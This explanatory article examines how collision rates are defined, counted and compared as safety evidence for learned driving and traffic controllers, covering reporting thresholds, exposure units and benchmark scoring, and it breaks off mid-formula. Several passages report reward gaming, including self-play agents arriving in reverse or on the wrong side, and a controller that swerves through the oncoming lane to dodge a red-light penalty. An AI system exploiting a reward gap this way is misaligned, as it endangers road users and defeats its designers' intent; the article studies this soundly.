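# Collision Rates and Severity Classes as Safety Evidence for Learned Driving and Traffic Controllers

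## What a learned controller is and what a collision rate claims about it

A learned controller is a program whose decisions come from a model trained on data or by trial and error, not from hand-written rules alone. Most learned controllers in road transport drive a single car, but a few act on traffic as a whole, such as by setting speed limits along a highway. A collision rate is the number of collisions of a stated kind divided by a stated amount of driving or testing. Developers, regulators and journalists usually use it to judge whether such a controller is safe.

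The meaning of a collision rate depends on who is driving. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, and no human has to be ready to take over. Level 5 has no such conditions. Here, "automated driving system" (ADS) means a Level 4 system.

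A human driver can prevent a collision by taking over from a Level 2 system in time, so the system's collision record reflects the human and the system together. A Level 4 system doesn't rely on a human to take over. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo, argues that every kind of crash counts for a system that does all the driving. Researchers could judge airbags by frontal crashes, by contrast, because that is where airbags work.

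### How a controller learns

The oldest method is imitation. Engineers record people driving and train a neural network to produce the driver's action from what the driver saw. PilotNet, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats as the modern reference point, learned to turn camera images into steering this way. Imitation is weak at correcting mistakes because good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the recordings hold few examples of steering back. A small error takes the car into a situation the training barely covered, which leads to larger errors that compound.

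Reinforcement learning trains the network with a score instead of demonstrations. The designers define a reward, such as plus one for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision, and an algorithm adjusts the network over many simulated attempts to raise the total score. Waymo trains its driving software partly this way, in a simulator, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

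Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the controller also drive the other cars, so the traffic improves as the controller does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days, using a simulator called Gigaflow and no human driving data. But the copies can settle on habits no human shares. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The paper combined self-play with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. When the controller drove among replayed human traffic, the share of test scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%.

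"End-to-end" describes a system's structure, and engineers can combine it with any of these training methods. Older systems had separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a driving plan. The British company Wayve trains a single model for the entire task, and Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines end-to-end design with self-play, using a self-play teacher to train camera-based models. Waymo uses a hybrid design, in which a learned model proposes a path and a separate layer checks it before the car follows it.

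A learned traffic controller manages vehicles that it does not drive. A clear example runs on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles display variable speed limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning...*, trained the controller in a traffic simulator. Every 30 seconds it picks a limit between 30 and 70 mph for each gantry, based on nearby traffic speed and density and the limit at the next gantry downstream. The reward favours low limits in congestion, a smooth step down towards the back of a queue, and high limits when the road is clear. Hand-written rules block or correct outputs that break the operator's constraints, such as a drop of more than 10 mph between neighbouring signs. Collisions under this controller happen between other people's cars, whose drivers may ignore the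 signs. The training runs assumed that only 5% would comply.

### Where collision figures come from

An open-loop test gives the controller a recorded moment and compares the resulting plan with the recorded traffic, which the plan cannot affect. A "collision" in such a test means that the planned path overlaps where another car was. These tests require few resources and are easy to repeat, but as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with others or recovery from a mistake.

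In a closed-loop test, the car goes where the controller sends it, and the controller's next view comes from there. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading end-to-end models only on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores each plan on its own, four of the models succeeded on 86–95% of turns under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same four passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more relaxed. The gap arises because NAVSIM tests only positions on or near the path a human drove, so the models never have to deal with their own errors. At-fault collisions with other vehicles made up about a tenth of the failures. Counting only crashes between vehicles would therefore miss the most common failures, in which the car left the road or ran into the static scene beside it.

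The term "closed-loop" does not specify how the other road users behave. In log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes the trade-off: the trajectories are real and the runs are repeatable, but the traffic never reacts. If the tested car brakes where the original driver did not, the replayed car behind can drive into it. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore report two numbers for their 30-minute controller: contact of any kind in 2.0% of scenes and at-fault contact in 0.7%. *Lao Siji* (2026), which also uses log replay, scores a run zero only if the tested car was at fault in the collision.

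Simulators can also make the traffic reactive, often with a simple formula that keeps a gap to the car ahead. But cars controlled by a crude formula will sometimes swerve into the car under test.

Sources also use the term "open-loop" differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replayed traffic "open-loop simulation", while the research papers call it closed-loop testing as long as the tested car moves freely. Open-loop testing can also use live data instead of old recordings. For the first ten weeks of 2024, the Nashville controller processed live sensor data without posting any speed limits, and then it took over the signs.

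The remaining source is road operation, where the collisions and the other drivers are real. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. A federal order requires US companies to report certain ADS crashes to the federal road safety agency, but Scanlon and colleagues note that it does not require them to report mileage. Outsiders therefore have to ask the company for its mileage before they can calculate a collision rate.

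### The formula and the choices inside it

Every figure from these sources has the same form:

$$\text{collision rate} = \frac{\text{events of a stated kind}}{\text{exposure}}$$

Calculating a collision rate is simple division. The difficult part is deciding which contacts count, how severe they must be, who was at fault, what unit of exposure to use, which drivers to compare with, and how much of the result is due to chance.

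Excluding collisions that weren't the controller's fault can greatly lower its collision rate. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran their controller in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded Waymo scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, or 0.42%. They reviewed every collision and attributed 55.6% to the simulator's own reactive cars and 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision already under way. They judged the remaining five, or 0.011% of scenes, at-fault and avoidable. The same runs therefore give two rates that differ by a factor of 37. The sorting looks reasonable, but the developers did it themselves and after the fact, which is weaker evidence than a rule fixed in advance. Five is also such a small count that a second set of scenes could easily have produced three or eight.

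Exposure is less obvious. Cornelisse and colleagues count collisions per scene, and a scene lasts nine seconds, so their 10,000 test scenes amount to 25 hours of traffic. Pure self-play had 213 at-fault collisions and the version with human data had 62, a ratio of about 3.4. But the pure self-play controller drives much faster, finishing its episodes in 3.8 seconds on average, against 6.4 seconds for the other. If those averages hold for the same scenes, the ratio per hour of driving is nearly six. Per mile it is roughly 3.4, because both controllers cover about the same routes. The appropriate ratio depends on whether the question is about trips, which calls for miles, or time on the road, which calls for hours, so researchers have to state which they used.

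The choice of human benchmark can affect how safe a controller looks as much as the fault rule does. With all its simulated drivers set to put safety first, Gigaflow went more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers across the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The controller looks nearly four times better than people by the national figure and about 120 times better by the San Francisco one. Both comparisons are weak evidence of safety because the simulated car met only copies of itself, and the researchers say that claims about real roads must wait.

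A collision rate depends on the minimum severity it counts, which can be any contact or only injury. If the minimum is low, scraped bumpers can far outnumber the crashes that hurt people.

In an invented example, a fleet drives 2 million miles in a city in one year, and its cars touch something 40 times. Twelve of these contacts lead to a police report, and a published fault rule assigns four of those to the controller. Human drivers in the same city have 5 police-reported crashes per million miles.

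| What the report counts | Events | Per million miles | Against the human figure of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contact | 40 | 20 | Four times as high |
| Police-reported crashes | 12 | 6 | Slightly higher |
| Police-reported crashes, controller at fault | 4 | 2 | 60% lower |

A critic publishes 20 and the company publishes 2, and both are being honest. But neither number is comparable to the human figure of 5, which leaves out minor scrapes but includes crashes the human did not cause. Only the middle row, at 6, covers the same kinds of crashes as the human figure, and with twelve events the difference between 6 and 5 could well be chance.

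### Why the figure weighs more when the controller is learned

An engineer can read a hand-written rule for red lights. The Gigaflow controller is a network of six million numbers, which is small by current standards. Even so, nobody can tell from those numbers what the car will do at a junction, so people find out by watching it drive.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained controllers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing a stop line while the light was red. They then reviewed 110 red-light violations in a different simulator. About 84% resulted from a mismatch between the two simulators' rules. In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the stop line. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so driving around it incurred no penalty. The car learned to do this without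 being programmed to. The same training also produced a useful behavior that nobody had programmed. The car tended to stop at stop signs when another vehicle was coming, even though it received no reward for obeying them. Still, 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed were dangerous.

Waymo gives this opacity as its reason for the separate checking layer, and warns that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". It has a commercial interest in saying so because its rivals build such systems, though the Tartu results also support the claim. Large hand-written programs also behave in ways their authors didn't expect, so the difference between them and learned controllers is probably one of degree, though a large one.

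Retraining makes this problem worse, because a small change in training can substantially change how a controller drives. Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters in the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Its pass rate on turns rose from 19% to 76% in the simulator used for training, and from 3% to 47% in one it had never trained in. Further training on examples of recovering from a bad angle improved its recovery when they deliberately pushed the car off line (23 recoveries out of 27, against 14 for a control with equally long training), but did not improve its performance on turns it drove by itself. The amount of training data also has a large effect. Cornelisse and colleagues raised the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000 without changing the network or the reward, and at-fault collisions fell from 14% of scenes to 0.7%.

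A collision rate therefore applies to one version of a controller. The Nashville team had put out 16 software releases by December 2024, though not every one changed the learned part. Waymo retrains its driver on the fleet's own experience and releases each new version after it passes an internal safety review, which is similar to an engineering safety case. A collision total over 200 million miles therefore combines many versions, most of them no longer in use. If each release was safer than the one before, the total makes the current version look worse than it is. The older miles will also hide, for some time, any decline in safety in the latest release.

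## Counting crashes on the road: thresholds, units and miles

Every record of road crashes has a reporting threshold, the least serious event that someone has to write down. The threshold has usually been much lower for automated cars than for human drivers, and the main American threshold for automated cars changed in June 2025.

### From a scrape to an injury

The lowest threshold is any contact, or any contact that leaves a mark. Since 2014, California has required companies testing Level 4 cars to report crashes with any property damage (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Under such rules, many reported crashes are trivial. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported to the federal government, the Delta-V (the change in a vehicle's velocity from the impact) was below 1 mph, which usually leaves a dent or a scratch.

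The next threshold is whether a crash must be reported to the police. Human drivers typically have to report a crash once the damage reaches $1,000, though many don't. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' written accounts of 736 Level 4 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%. The share ranged from 13% in Los Angeles to 33% in Phoenix, and it was 35% for the robotaxi company Cruise and 18–19% for the others. These judgements are subjective, although at least two of the three authors had to agree on each. Still, the share varies too much to estimate police-reportable crashes as a fixed fraction of all reported contacts.

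An insurance claim is harder to place on the scale because it depends on someone asking for money. A driver may claim for a scratched door that the police never hear about, or pay for a larger repair without claiming.

Counts of airbag crashes depend much less on anyone's decision to report, but researchers still have to say whose airbag they mean. For every million miles driven up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were in 0.29 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 0.05 that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself.

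Waymo's rate for crashes with any reported injury was 0.67 per million miles, more than twice the rate for crashes with an airbag deployment. This class includes minor injuries, many of which come from impacts too gentle to set off an airbag. The rate for crashes with serious injury or death was 0.01 per million miles.

A tow-away does not always indicate a hard crash when the car is automated. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, a set of recommendations for studies of automated fleets, warn that a light impact can disable an automated car's sensors, so that the car needs a tow after a bump that a human driver would have driven away from.

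### What companies must report to the federal government

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order (SGO) in June 2021 to help it find defects in driving automation. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) followed within weeks and did not change the reporting criteria. It defined a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in any damage, injury or death. For an automated driving system (ADS), any damage was enough to require a report. A second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023 and, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), partly formalized what NHTSA already required in practice.

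The thresholds changed with NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. A company now has five days to report an ADS crash if any of these things happened:

- someone died, or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed in any vehicle;
- any vehicle needed towing.

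Other ADS crashes go into a monthly report only if they caused property damage and meet at least one of three conditions: the company expects the damage to exceed $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or the automated car struck another vehicle or object. The definition of a crash stayed the same. In all the invented cases below, the ADS is driving on a public road.

| Event | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
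|---|---|---|
| Another car bumps the automated car: $600 damage, nobody hurt | Reportable | Not reportable |
| The automated car bumps another car: $600 damage, nobody hurt | Reportable | Reportable |
| The automated car scrapes a bollard: $600 damage | Reportable | Reportable |
| Another car bumps the automated car: $3,000 damage, nobody hurt | Reportable | Reportable |
| Another car bumps the automated car: $600 damage, a passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital | Reportable | Not reportable, on the order's wording |

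The last row matters for injury statistics. Waymo (2025) expects the change not to affect its injury series, arguing that every injury crash still meets the criteria. The order's wording doesn't quite support that, because neither list includes an injury without a hospital trip. The gap is probably small, since even a light knock can break an expensive sensor and push the damage over $1,000, and companies may report the remaining cases anyway. But 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes up to June 2026 were front-to-rear collisions, the type most likely to cause a minor neck injury with little damage.

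NHTSA has since reviewed the order and kept it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, it answered fourteen public comments, declined to change the thresholds and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. It said the $1,000 rule was meant to filter out many crashes in which someone hits a stationary automated car, since reports of minor "fender benders" seldom help an investigation. This is a sensible way to look for defects, but because the rule depends on who struck whom, it also removes minor impacts to moving automated cars.

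### What a new threshold does to a trend

Suppose a fleet has ten reportable crashes per million miles under the old rule. In four, another car hits the automated car lightly. In three, the automated car strikes something. In the other three, another car hits the automated car hard enough to cause more than $1,000 of damage. The new rule excludes the four light hits. With no change in driving, the reported rate falls to six crashes per million miles, so the fleet looks 40% safer. The share of crashes in which the automated car did the striking rises from 30% to 50%, so the fleet also looks more aggressive.

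A similar effect may already be visible in Waymo's figures. In an early study that Scanlon and colleagues cite in the RAVE checklist, 48% of Waymo's reported crashes had a Delta-V below 1 mph, compared with 41% in the total to June 2026. The share may have fallen because crashes became more severe, or because the new rule removes mostly light crashes from the count.

The number of raw records should also fall because one report per crash is now usually enough. Under the earlier versions, several companies often had to report the same crash. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both filed, as did Waymo and the contractor that employed its test drivers. Because of these duplicates and updates to earlier reports, Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records. A chart that counts rows would therefore show a drop in 2025 even if the number of crashes had held steady.

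NHTSA publishes separate data files for the periods before and after the third amendment, and analysts can likewise start a new line on their charts at 16 June 2025. They can also restrict the whole series to events that were reportable throughout, such as airbag deployments. Waymo did this and stopped comparing its any-damage rate with that of human drivers, because no human crash records use the same asymmetric reporting rule. The loss was small because Waymo already considered that benchmark its least trustworthy.

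### Crashes, crashed vehicles and injured people

Once the threshold is settled, there are still three things to count. US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, while Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. These figures give two different rates:

$$\frac{5{,}930{,}496\ \text{crashes}}{3.2\ \text{trillion miles}} \approx 1.9\ \text{per million miles}$$

$$\frac{10{,}528{,}849\ \text{crashed vehicles}}{3.2\ \text{trillion miles}} \approx 3.3\ \text{per million miles}$$

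The first is a crash-level rate and the second is a crashed-vehicle rate. The second is about 1.8 times as high because a crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average.

A company's figure for its own fleet is nearly always a crashed-vehicle rate. Waymo illustrates how this differs from a crash-level rate with two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That makes one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. If an automated car drives 100 miles and collides with someone outside the fleet, its rate is 1 per 100 miles, because the other driver's miles are not in the fleet's total. The automated car crashed as often as each of the humans, but it looks twice as bad when compared with the crash-level figure of 0.5. Similarly, a fleet that matched the national crashed-vehicle rate of 3.3 would look almost 80% worse than human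 drivers if someone compared it with the crash-level rate of 1.9.

This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often give the number of crashes but not the number of vehicles involved. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared their simulated drivers with a national benchmark of one crash per 829,000 km. That is about 1.9 crashes per million miles, so it appears to be a crash-level rate. It suits their simulator only if they counted a collision between two cars as one incident rather than two.

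The usual unit for automated fleets is incidents per million miles (IPMM). In Waymo's data, each crashed vehicle counts as one incident, so two fleet cars that hit each other add two to the count, even if the company files a single report.

A person-level rate counts the people killed or hurt, as the national death rate does. In 2024 that rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles, from 39,345 deaths. A person-level rate measures the burden on society well, but it can fall as a fleet grows even if each car crashes just as often. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and collide, injuring two people. If one car belongs to the fleet, the fleet has two injured people per 100 miles. If both do, it has two per 200 miles, which is half the rate. Dividing the number of injured people by the number of vehicles in the crash removes this effect, but it gives injuries in crashes with few vehicles more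 weight than injuries in pile-ups. The SGO data can't supply a person-level rate, since companies report only the worst injury in each crash and not how many people were hurt.

### Why crashes per mile compare better than miles per crash

Companies can also turn the fraction over and report how far their cars travel between crashes. The information is the same, and the distance is easier to picture, but differences between distances mislead. The RAVE checklist contains a worked pair:

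| | Miles per crash | Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 1 | 1.33 | 25% |
| System B | 500,000 | 250,000 | 2 | 4 | 50% |

Systems A and B each go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their benchmarks, but over 2 million miles system A prevents fewer than one crash and system B prevents four. This is because the number of crashes over a given distance is proportional to the crash rate per mile and inversely proportional to the distance between crashes.

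Crash rates per mile are also easier to combine than distances between crashes. If a fleet drives half its miles in a city where it has 1 crash per million miles and half in one where it has 4, its overall rate is the average, 2.5. Averaging the distances between crashes, 1,000,000 and 250,000 miles, gives 625,000 miles, but the correct overall distance is 400,000. A fleet with no crashes has a rate of zero, and its distance between crashes is undefined.

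### Which events stay in the count

After removing duplicates, Teoh and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the 977 incidents. A human was driving in 107, 88 happened away from public roads, in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways, and 76 were not really crashes, such as cars running over small debris or being struck by the arm of a parking gate. Some incidents met more than one of these criteria, so the exclusions removed 239 in all. Two more had accounts too incomplete to judge. Of the 1,692 original records, about 160 described a separate crash on a public road that someone might have reported to the police.

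Analysts usually exclude crashes on private property because police seldom record them for human drivers. If the fleet's mileage still includes driving on private property, its crash rate will be slightly too low.

Waymo leaves a car out of its count of crashed vehicles if it is in park in a valid space, even with its software running, because police records treat a parked car as a fixed object. One SGO report covers two Waymo cars but adds only one crashed vehicle because the other was parked. A robotaxi that is hit while stopped in a traffic lane is still counted.

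An automated car can contribute to a crash without touching anyone, for example by braking so sharply that two cars behind it collide. Companies must report such a crash to NHTSA if it meets the damage or injury criteria. Police records don't list a vehicle that made no contact, so Waymo excludes these events from its comparison with human drivers. That keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out crashes that a learned controller with an unusual driving style might cause more often than people do. A separate count of no-contact crashes would include them without distorting the main rate.

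Counting crashes the way human crash records do can also add events. In one case, a rider fell off a minibike, and the riderless bike tumbled into a Waymo car's lane and hit the car. The SGO report listed no injuries because the collision with the car had not hurt anyone. Waymo later reclassified the event as an injury crash because a police database would have counted any injury in the sequence.

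When a test car with a safety driver crashes, it can be unclear whether to count the human or the system as the driver. If a crash counts as manual because the human grabbed the wheel half a second before impact, the system's record leaves out crashes that the human reacted too late to prevent. Teoh and colleagues therefore counted a crash as automated when the human took over only to avoid an imminent collision. NHTSA requires a report if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It kept this window in 2026 to allow for the handover and for confusion about who was in control. The window is useful for investigating crashes, but a crash rate needs the narrower rule because a human can do a lot of ordinary driving in 30 seconds.

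### Miles, hours and trips

Miles are the standard measure of exposure. In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues counted nearly 20 studies over a decade that compared automated cars with a benchmark, and all of them used miles. They adopt criteria from insurance, where a good measure of exposure should rise in proportion to the expected loss, be objective and easy to check, and have a history of use. Miles do well on the last two criteria because odometers record them and public traffic statistics use them.

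Crash rates per mile are an imperfect measure of driving safety because some miles are much riskier than others. When Waymo tested in San Francisco, it first drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After it opened a commercial service, demand drew the cars into denser districts, and the human crash rate for the places it drove rose to more than 30% above the average. A steady crash rate per mile over that period would have meant that the driving had improved.

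Counting crashes per hour instead of per mile would make a fleet in slow city traffic look better compared with a faster one, just as it widened the gap between Cornelisse and colleagues' two self-play controllers. Hours also include the time a robotaxi spends stopped in traffic, when other cars can still hit it. Matching hours for human drivers are hard to find, because the public statistics behind the usual benchmarks record distance.

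A passenger who wants to know how likely a crash is on the way home can use a rate per trip. This rate suits a fleet less well because robotaxis also drive empty between passengers and to their depots. Dividing all crashes by passenger trips makes a fleet with many empty miles look worse, and leaving out crashes on empty runs ignores the risk to people outside the car. Waymo calls its driverless mileage "rider-only", but Teoh and colleagues point out that many of those cars were empty.

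Some older studies of safety features did not measure exposure directly. They estimated the amount of driving from the number of crashes that the feature should not affect, such as being hit from behind. This doesn't work for a system that controls the whole drive, because its braking affects how often other vehicles hit it from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than cars with human drivers. Using those collisions to estimate exposure would understate the fleet's driving by 40% and inflate its other crash rates by about two-thirds.

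## Counting collisions in simulation and benchmark tests

A simulator logs every contact, however light, so nobody has to decide which crashes to report. But researchers still decide what counts as a contact, how much driving each test covers and which situations the car faces. These choices can change a model's collision rate severalfold, and few people who read the results table check the scoring code that contains them.

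### The open-loop rate on nuScenes

The usual source of open-loop collision rates is nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, mostly from Boston and Singapore. Researchers keep 150 of the drives for testing. With one sample every half second, these give 6,019 moments at which a model has to plan. Scoring a plan takes four steps:

1. The model receives the camera images for that moment, usually with the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It returns six points where the car should be over the next three seconds, half a second apart.
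2. The scoring code looks up where the other road users really were at those six times and draws them on an occupancy grid, a map seen from above and divided into square cells. The cells are commonly 0.5 m wide.
3. The code places a box the size of the car at each planned point and checks whether it overlaps an occupied cell.
4. It combines the six answers into a score for the first second, the first two seconds and all three. The headline figure is usually the mean of those three scores, averaged over all samples.

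Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, using code from an earlier driving model called ST-P3.

Research groups differ on the fourth step. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the box overlaps something at point $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $N$ be the number of points up to the chosen horizon, so that $N = 6$ at three seconds. Two common protocols take their names from UniAD and VAD, end-to-end models published in 2023. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, proposed a corrected version:

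$$\text{VAD: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \qquad \text{UniAD: } c_N \qquad \text{corrected: } \max_{i \le N} c_i$$

The VAD protocol gives the share of points that overlap, as ST-P3's code does. The UniAD protocol checks only the last point. The corrected version counts the plan as a collision if any point overlaps. At three seconds, they score some invented plans as follows:

| Planned path | VAD | UniAD | Corrected |
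|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps a car only at 3.0 s | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlaps a car only at 1.5 s | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Overlaps a car from 2.0 s to 3.0 s | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the planned path passes through a car, but the UniAD protocol gives it a perfect score. The VAD protocol counts the overlap but treats five-sixths of the plan as safe, even though a car that crashes at 1.5 seconds would not still be driving at 2 seconds. Of the three protocols, only the corrected version matches the ordinary meaning of a collision.

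### One model, several collision rates

*Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li and Cui, 2024) reports a collision rate for UniAD of 0.12% under the VAD protocol and 0.31% under UniAD's own. The two protocols average collisions differently, which probably explains more than the whole gap, because the UniAD protocol leaves pedestrians out of the grid and that can only lower its rate.

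The choice of protocol can also reverse a ranking. Under the UniAD protocol, PARA-Drive comes first with a collision rate of 0.30%, just ahead of UniAD, while GenAD trails with 0.43%. Under the VAD protocol, UniAD leads with 0.12%, GenAD has 0.19% and PARA-Drive is last with 0.25%. Some published tables mix the two protocols. Zhai and colleagues copied UniAD's 0.31% and VAD's 0.14% from the VAD paper into neighbouring rows, which makes VAD look more than twice as safe as UniAD, although the two are about level under the VAD protocol.

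Most of these gaps are tiny. Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference between 0.19% and 0.14% is two or three samples out of 4,819. By the same calculation, PARA-Drive's lead of 0.01 percentage points over UniAD is about half a sample.

Even the number of samples varies. In the last three seconds of each recording, too little of the drive remains to check a full plan. Li and colleagues drop these samples, which leaves 5,119 of the 6,019, while other groups keep them and score the part they can. ST-P3's code filled in the missing positions with ones from a different recording, so some of its reference paths were wrong. The code also skips the first few samples of each drive because the model needs some history. That probably explains why Zhai and colleagues' test has 4,819 samples, which is 5,119 minus two for each of the 150 drives.

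### When human drivers "collide"

Zhai and colleagues ran the collision check on the paths that the human drivers had taken. None of the drivers had hit anything, but the check counted about 2% of the samples as collisions because its grid was too coarse. If a parked car covers even a small part of a 0.5 m cell, the whole cell counts as occupied, and a driver who passes close by appears to hit the car. With 0.6 m cells, the share rose to 3.0%.

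This false-alarm rate is several times larger than the scores that researchers use to rank models. A model can still score below 2% because the usual protocols count individual points, and scoring code can skip moments when the human path itself overlaps. But in tight spaces, a score of 0.1% or 0.3% partly depends on where the cells happen to lie.

The standard check also keeps the car's box pointing straight ahead while the path turns, so it misses some real overlaps at corners and reports some false ones. Besides changing the formula, Li and colleagues shrank the cells to 0.1 m and estimated the car's heading from its path. UniAD's average collision rate was then 0.62%, five times its rate under the VAD protocol. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a much wider definition to train a warning system, counting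 any plan that came within a metre of another road user.

| Source of UniAD's rate on nuScenes | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD protocol | Share of points that overlap | 0.12% |
| UniAD protocol | Overlap at the last point, pedestrians left out | 0.31% |
| Li and colleagues | Any overlap, finer grid, heading included | 0.62% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Within 1 m at any point in three seconds | 8.09% |

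The first three rates are averages over the one-, two- and three-second horizons. Small differences in how the groups ran UniAD may explain some of the spread, but hardly a 67-fold difference.

Even with a better formula, nuScenes doesn't test collision avoidance, because almost three-quarters of its data is straight driving, where holding the current speed and direction usually works. Zhai and colleagues built a small network that used only the car's own motion and a driving command, with no cameras, and its collision rate was 0.19%. When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, its collision rate under their stricter definition rose only from 0.33% to 0.54%, still below UniAD's 0.62% with working cameras.

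The standard collision rate doesn't count hitting kerbs, so it can also improve while the driving gets worse. UniAD has an optional final step that nudges its path away from other vehicles. Li and colleagues found that this step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the share of paths that crossed the edge of the road rose from 1.7% to 7.8%.

### Episodes, kilometres and steps

In a closed-loop test the car actually moves, so researchers can divide collisions by distance, time or the number of runs. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, tested TransFuser++, a leading open-source driving model, in the CARLA simulator. They used 20 long routes, about 250 km in total, in a simulated town that the model had not seen in training. On average over three evaluations, the model covered 97.94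 km and had 1.647 collisions per kilometre, or about 161 collisions each time. The same result looks very different in other units:

| Unit | Result | What the conversion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Per mile | 2.65 | Nothing more |
| Per route | 8.1 | Distance driven and number of routes |
| Per 1,000 simulator steps | 0.46 at 20 km/h, 0.23 at 10 km/h | Length of a step and average speed, including stops |
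| Share of routes with a collision | Nearly 100% if collisions strike at random | How the collisions cluster |

The speeds are assumptions, because Koran and colleagues give no average speed. CARLA advances in steps of 50 milliseconds, so 1,000 steps last 50 seconds. At 20 km/h the car covers 278 metres and has 0.46 collisions. "Step" is also ambiguous. The researchers recorded training data four times a second, and if a step means one of those frames, 1,000 steps last 250 seconds and the car has 2.3 collisions.

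The share of routes with a collision depends heavily on how long the routes are. If collisions strike at random with an average of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of at least one in $d$ kilometres is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda d}$$

At 1.647 collisions per kilometre, the chance of at least one collision would be 22% on a 150-metre route and over 99.9% over the 4.9 km that the car covered on an average route. "Collisions in 22% of episodes" therefore tells readers very little about how often the car crashes unless the paper also gives the length of an episode.

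The collision count also depends on whether an episode ends at first contact. If it does, each episode records at most one collision, and the car never reaches the rest of the route, which may be harder. Koran and colleagues' car kept driving after a crash, so it could average eight collisions per route. They found that one collision often leads to further trouble, such as the car getting blocked and running out of time. If crashes were independent, stopping at first contact would leave the rate per kilometre unchanged, but the 20 routes would yield only about 12 km of driving. If one crash makes another more likely, stopping at first contact would lower the rate. A per-kilometre rate should therefore be reported with an explanation of what happens after a crash and whether continuous contact with another car counts as one collision or many.

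### Composite scores

Most benchmarks fold collisions into a single score with progress and rule-keeping. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving models, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. In version 2.0, every infraction multiplied that factor by a number below one. This created a perverse incentive, because a car could raise its score by stopping before it hit anything else. Version 2.1 uses a different penalty:

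$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

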